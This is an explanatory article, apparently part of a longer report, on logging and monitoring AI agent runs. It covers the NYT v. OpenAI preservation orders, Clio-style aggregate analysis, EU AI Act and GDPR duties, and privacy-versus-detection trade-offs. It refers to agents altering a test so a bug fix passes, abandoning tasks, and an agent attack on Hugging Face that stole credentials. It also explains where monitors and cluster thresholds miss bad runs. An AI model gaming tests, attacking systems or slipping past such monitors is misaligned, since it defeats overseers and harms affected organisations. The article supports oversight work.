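The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers say ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted its stored conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI hadn't said it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

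According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as the API. It therefore also covered agents that other companies had built on the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

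In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People delete chats for many reasons, so a deletion reveals little about any one user. But if people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the surviving chats would understate how common that use was.

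OpenAI's duty to set aside new data lasted 136 days and ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them news sites. The stipulation gives no date for deleting the stored data, so a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may still exist.

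In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A company that can only pause deletion for everyone at once will be in a weak position to ask a court for a narrower order.

### Twenty million conversations as evidence

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the deleted chats it had set aside. The publishers mainly sought a sample of OpenAI's ordinary stored conversations. They asked for 120 million and provisionally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

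Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles also requires the conversations in which it did not reproduce any, just as calculating a cheating rate requires a count of all runs.

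Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: cutting the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting the use of the data by court order. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). He gave users' privacy less weight than that of people in a wiretapping case, partly because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. This reasoning fits agent logs poorly. An agent found the message from the shop's colleague in the staff chat, and he had not given it to OpenAI or any other AI company.

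OpenAI's first version, produced in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say that even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

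In a motion filed in July 2026, they ask the court to punish OpenAI for misrepresenting what it could search and for deleting evidence. They also accuse OpenAI of replacing 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, but the figures they itemise add up to nearly 9%. They count about a million conversations replaced because of deletions and 731,402 because of a processing error. They also cite a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. Without such documentation, even a complete log can be hard to use as evidence.

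Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Much of the testimony the motion relies on is blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't judge the strongest accusations. In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

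The publishers have called OpenAI's privacy argument "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Their best evidence is that by June 2023 the company had assembled a set of 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, for its own research. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce that set and another of 10 million (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The larger set suggests that removing names was feasible. The privacy question remains open, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone without a name.

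### How Clio studies conversations in groups

Anthropic's staff can learn from stored conversations without reading them one by one, by using a system called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes its main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, usually the user's request, and leaves out identifying details.
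2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary with names or locations gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.

*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages of protection if the stages make the same mistakes, as overlapping monitors can. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any of its members. Anthropic says it regularly audits the safeguards.

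*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool to study millions of interactions with agents, in Claude Code and through Anthropic's API. It examined how much autonomy people grant, how that changes with experience, what work agents do and whether their actions are risky. Among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a repost of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Experienced users let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

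This method finds common patterns well but is poor at finding a single bad run. In the shop's discount run, an accurate description of the user's request would be "fix a discount bug", which leaves out the altered test. A description of the agent's edits might include the altered test, but the run could still be placed in a large cluster of ordinary test changes.

If the run were unusual enough for its own cluster, the size limit could remove it. With a minimum of 50 runs per cluster, a study would need about five million runs before it could expect to see a cluster for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Even frequent misbehaviour can come from too few users to meet the limit. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they all belonged to one company, so a system that requires many users per cluster could have discarded their runs. An operator who relies on such summaries for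 privacy still needs automated monitors that read individual runs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in certain products. The shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider, through its design | The system can automatically record relevant events throughout its lifetime |
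| 19 | The provider, for logs under its control | Keep them for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer (the organisation using the system), for logs under its control | The same minimum, plus a duty to monitor the system's operation |

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 12, relevant events are those that help identify risks or substantial modifications, or that support monitoring after the system is on the market. An agent's change to its own code or prompt could count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it. The Act doesn't list the fields an agent's log should contain or require a full transcript.

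An agent often involves several companies, so it matters who controls the logs. Suppose a hospital uses a recruitment agent that a software firm built on another company's model. The software firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, and each must keep the logs it controls. Neither should rely on the model company to have a copy. OpenAI, for example, normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and keeps no copy under a zero-retention agreement.

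These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they won't cover runs like those behind the Hugging Face incident, because the Act excludes most testing and development before a system goes on the market.

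Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and a planned European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025, and the slow progress of standards was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Until then, each company must decide for itself which events are relevant.

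### Data-protection limits

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires and limits how long an operator may keep it in identifiable form. Possible future use is therefore a poor justification for storing every message an agent reads.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with an exception for data that EU or national law requires the operator to keep. A job applicant therefore couldn't normally use the right to remove an event that the AI Act requires the deployer to log. But the exception would be hard to apply to a complete copy of a colleague's messages that happened to be in the same run.

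A US court order isn't an obligation under EU or member-state law, so Wang's order left OpenAI with conflicting duties in Europe. A separate exception for legal claims might have helped the company. The 2025 stipulation removed much of the conflict by excluding European data.

Agent logs also record people at work, including when they gave instructions, which warnings they dismissed and how often they approved an action without reading it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to privacy of an employee who lost his job after his employer read his private messages on a work account. Among other failings, the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that wants to monitor an agent should therefore tell staff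 what the log contains and who can read it. Employee consent is a weak legal basis, because staff may not feel free to refuse.

The purpose of the monitoring also affects how the law treats it. A monitor that checks for an agent's attempts to edit its tests has a narrow purpose. If managers use AI to rate employees from the same transcripts, the AI Act may classify that rating system as high-risk, even though the coding agent is not.

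### What each safeguard costs in detection

Operators can reduce the privacy risk in several ways, but most of them also remove evidence.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Passwords and personal details never enter the log | Permanent loss of anything removed by mistake |
| Hashes in place of content | The log can reveal a change without the text | No record of what the change was |
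| Content encrypted under separate keys | Nobody can read a run alone | Delay in urgent investigations |
| Short retention, longer for flagged runs | Less data to leak or hand over | Loss of bad runs that the monitors missed |
| Access logs for reviewers | Managers can detect staff who read runs without a reason | Almost none |

**Redaction** can destroy the evidence an investigator needs. In the discount run, a program that masks all prices would record the agent's edit as "[number] to [number]", hiding the change from 90 to 100. Replacing each sensitive value with a consistent label, such as "password 1", works better because an investigator can still see that the password an agent read at step 3 is the one it sent elsewhere at step 9.

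A label made with a keyed hash, which includes a secret key, can also let an organisation search its logs for values that another organisation reports. If OpenAI had kept only keyed hashes of the credentials its agents stole, it could still have used the same key to hash the credentials that Hugging Face reported and looked for matches.

**Hashes without a key** protect short values poorly. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes per second would test them all in ten seconds. Hashes work best for prompts and grader files, where an operator mainly needs to know whether the text changed. They are little help in detecting task abandonment, because someone has to read the agent's claim and compare it with its work.

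**Separate keys** preserve the most evidence. An automated monitor can read each run before the harness encrypts it, and a reviewer who wants to read a flagged run needs a key from someone else, such as a privacy officer. Encryption also lets the operator erase data without breaking a hash chain, which deleting an entry would normally do. If the chain covers the encrypted text, the operator can destroy the key instead. The text becomes unreadable in every copy, including backups, and the chain still passes verification. To erase one customer's order without losing the whole run, the operator needs a different key for each tool result.

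Short retention works only if someone discovers the problem quickly. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack 69 days after the agents' first note on the message board. Under a strict 30-day limit, OpenAI would still have had records of the attack, but not of the behaviour that staff saw in May.

Storing flagged runs for longer helps only with the runs that monitors catch. In the earlier illustration, two layers of monitors caught 81 of 100 bad runs, so the other 19 would be deleted after 30 days. Keeping a random 1% of unflagged runs would preserve at least one of those 19 on only about one day in six.

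Access logs should record who opened a run, when and why. They hardly reduce reviewers' ability to detect agent misbehavior, but they work only if someone other than the reviewers checks them.

For most operators, a sensible compromise is to keep hashes, times and outcomes for at least six months and delete encrypted content sooner, unless a monitor flags the run or an investigation begins. Keeping the content longer is justified for agents with access to dangerous tools, because an attack may go undiscovered for months.

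### Who should hold the logs?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for knowing where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It assesses identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. Each measure can be more or less informative and more or less intrusive. The paper also discusses the risks of violating privacy and of concentrating power in whoever collects the information.

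The Hugging Face incident supports detailed logging, because investigators needed the agents' transcripts as well as a record of their actions to work out the agents' motives.

The incident is weaker support for having the model's developer collect logs centrally. The developer could then read source code, staff messages and business plans from all its customers, some of whom may be its competitors. A single breach or court order could expose them all. The developer may also be the company under investigation, as OpenAI was when it selected transcripts for METR to review.

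Leaving all the logs with deployers protects reasonably well against agents that misbehave, but hardly at all against customers who misuse agents on purpose. This is the best argument for central monitoring. A criminal who runs an agent won't report its logs, and a small business may never read its own. With central monitoring, the model company can also see one method of attack spread across many accounts.

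But the model company can detect such misuse without keeping every transcript. Its automated monitors can read runs as they happen and save only the flagged ones, while deployers keep the full logs and an outside auditor stores the hashes. Nobody can then search old runs centrally for a newly discovered kind of misuse, which is a real loss. Organisations can still compare specific evidence when they suspect a shared incident, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did without pooling their logs.
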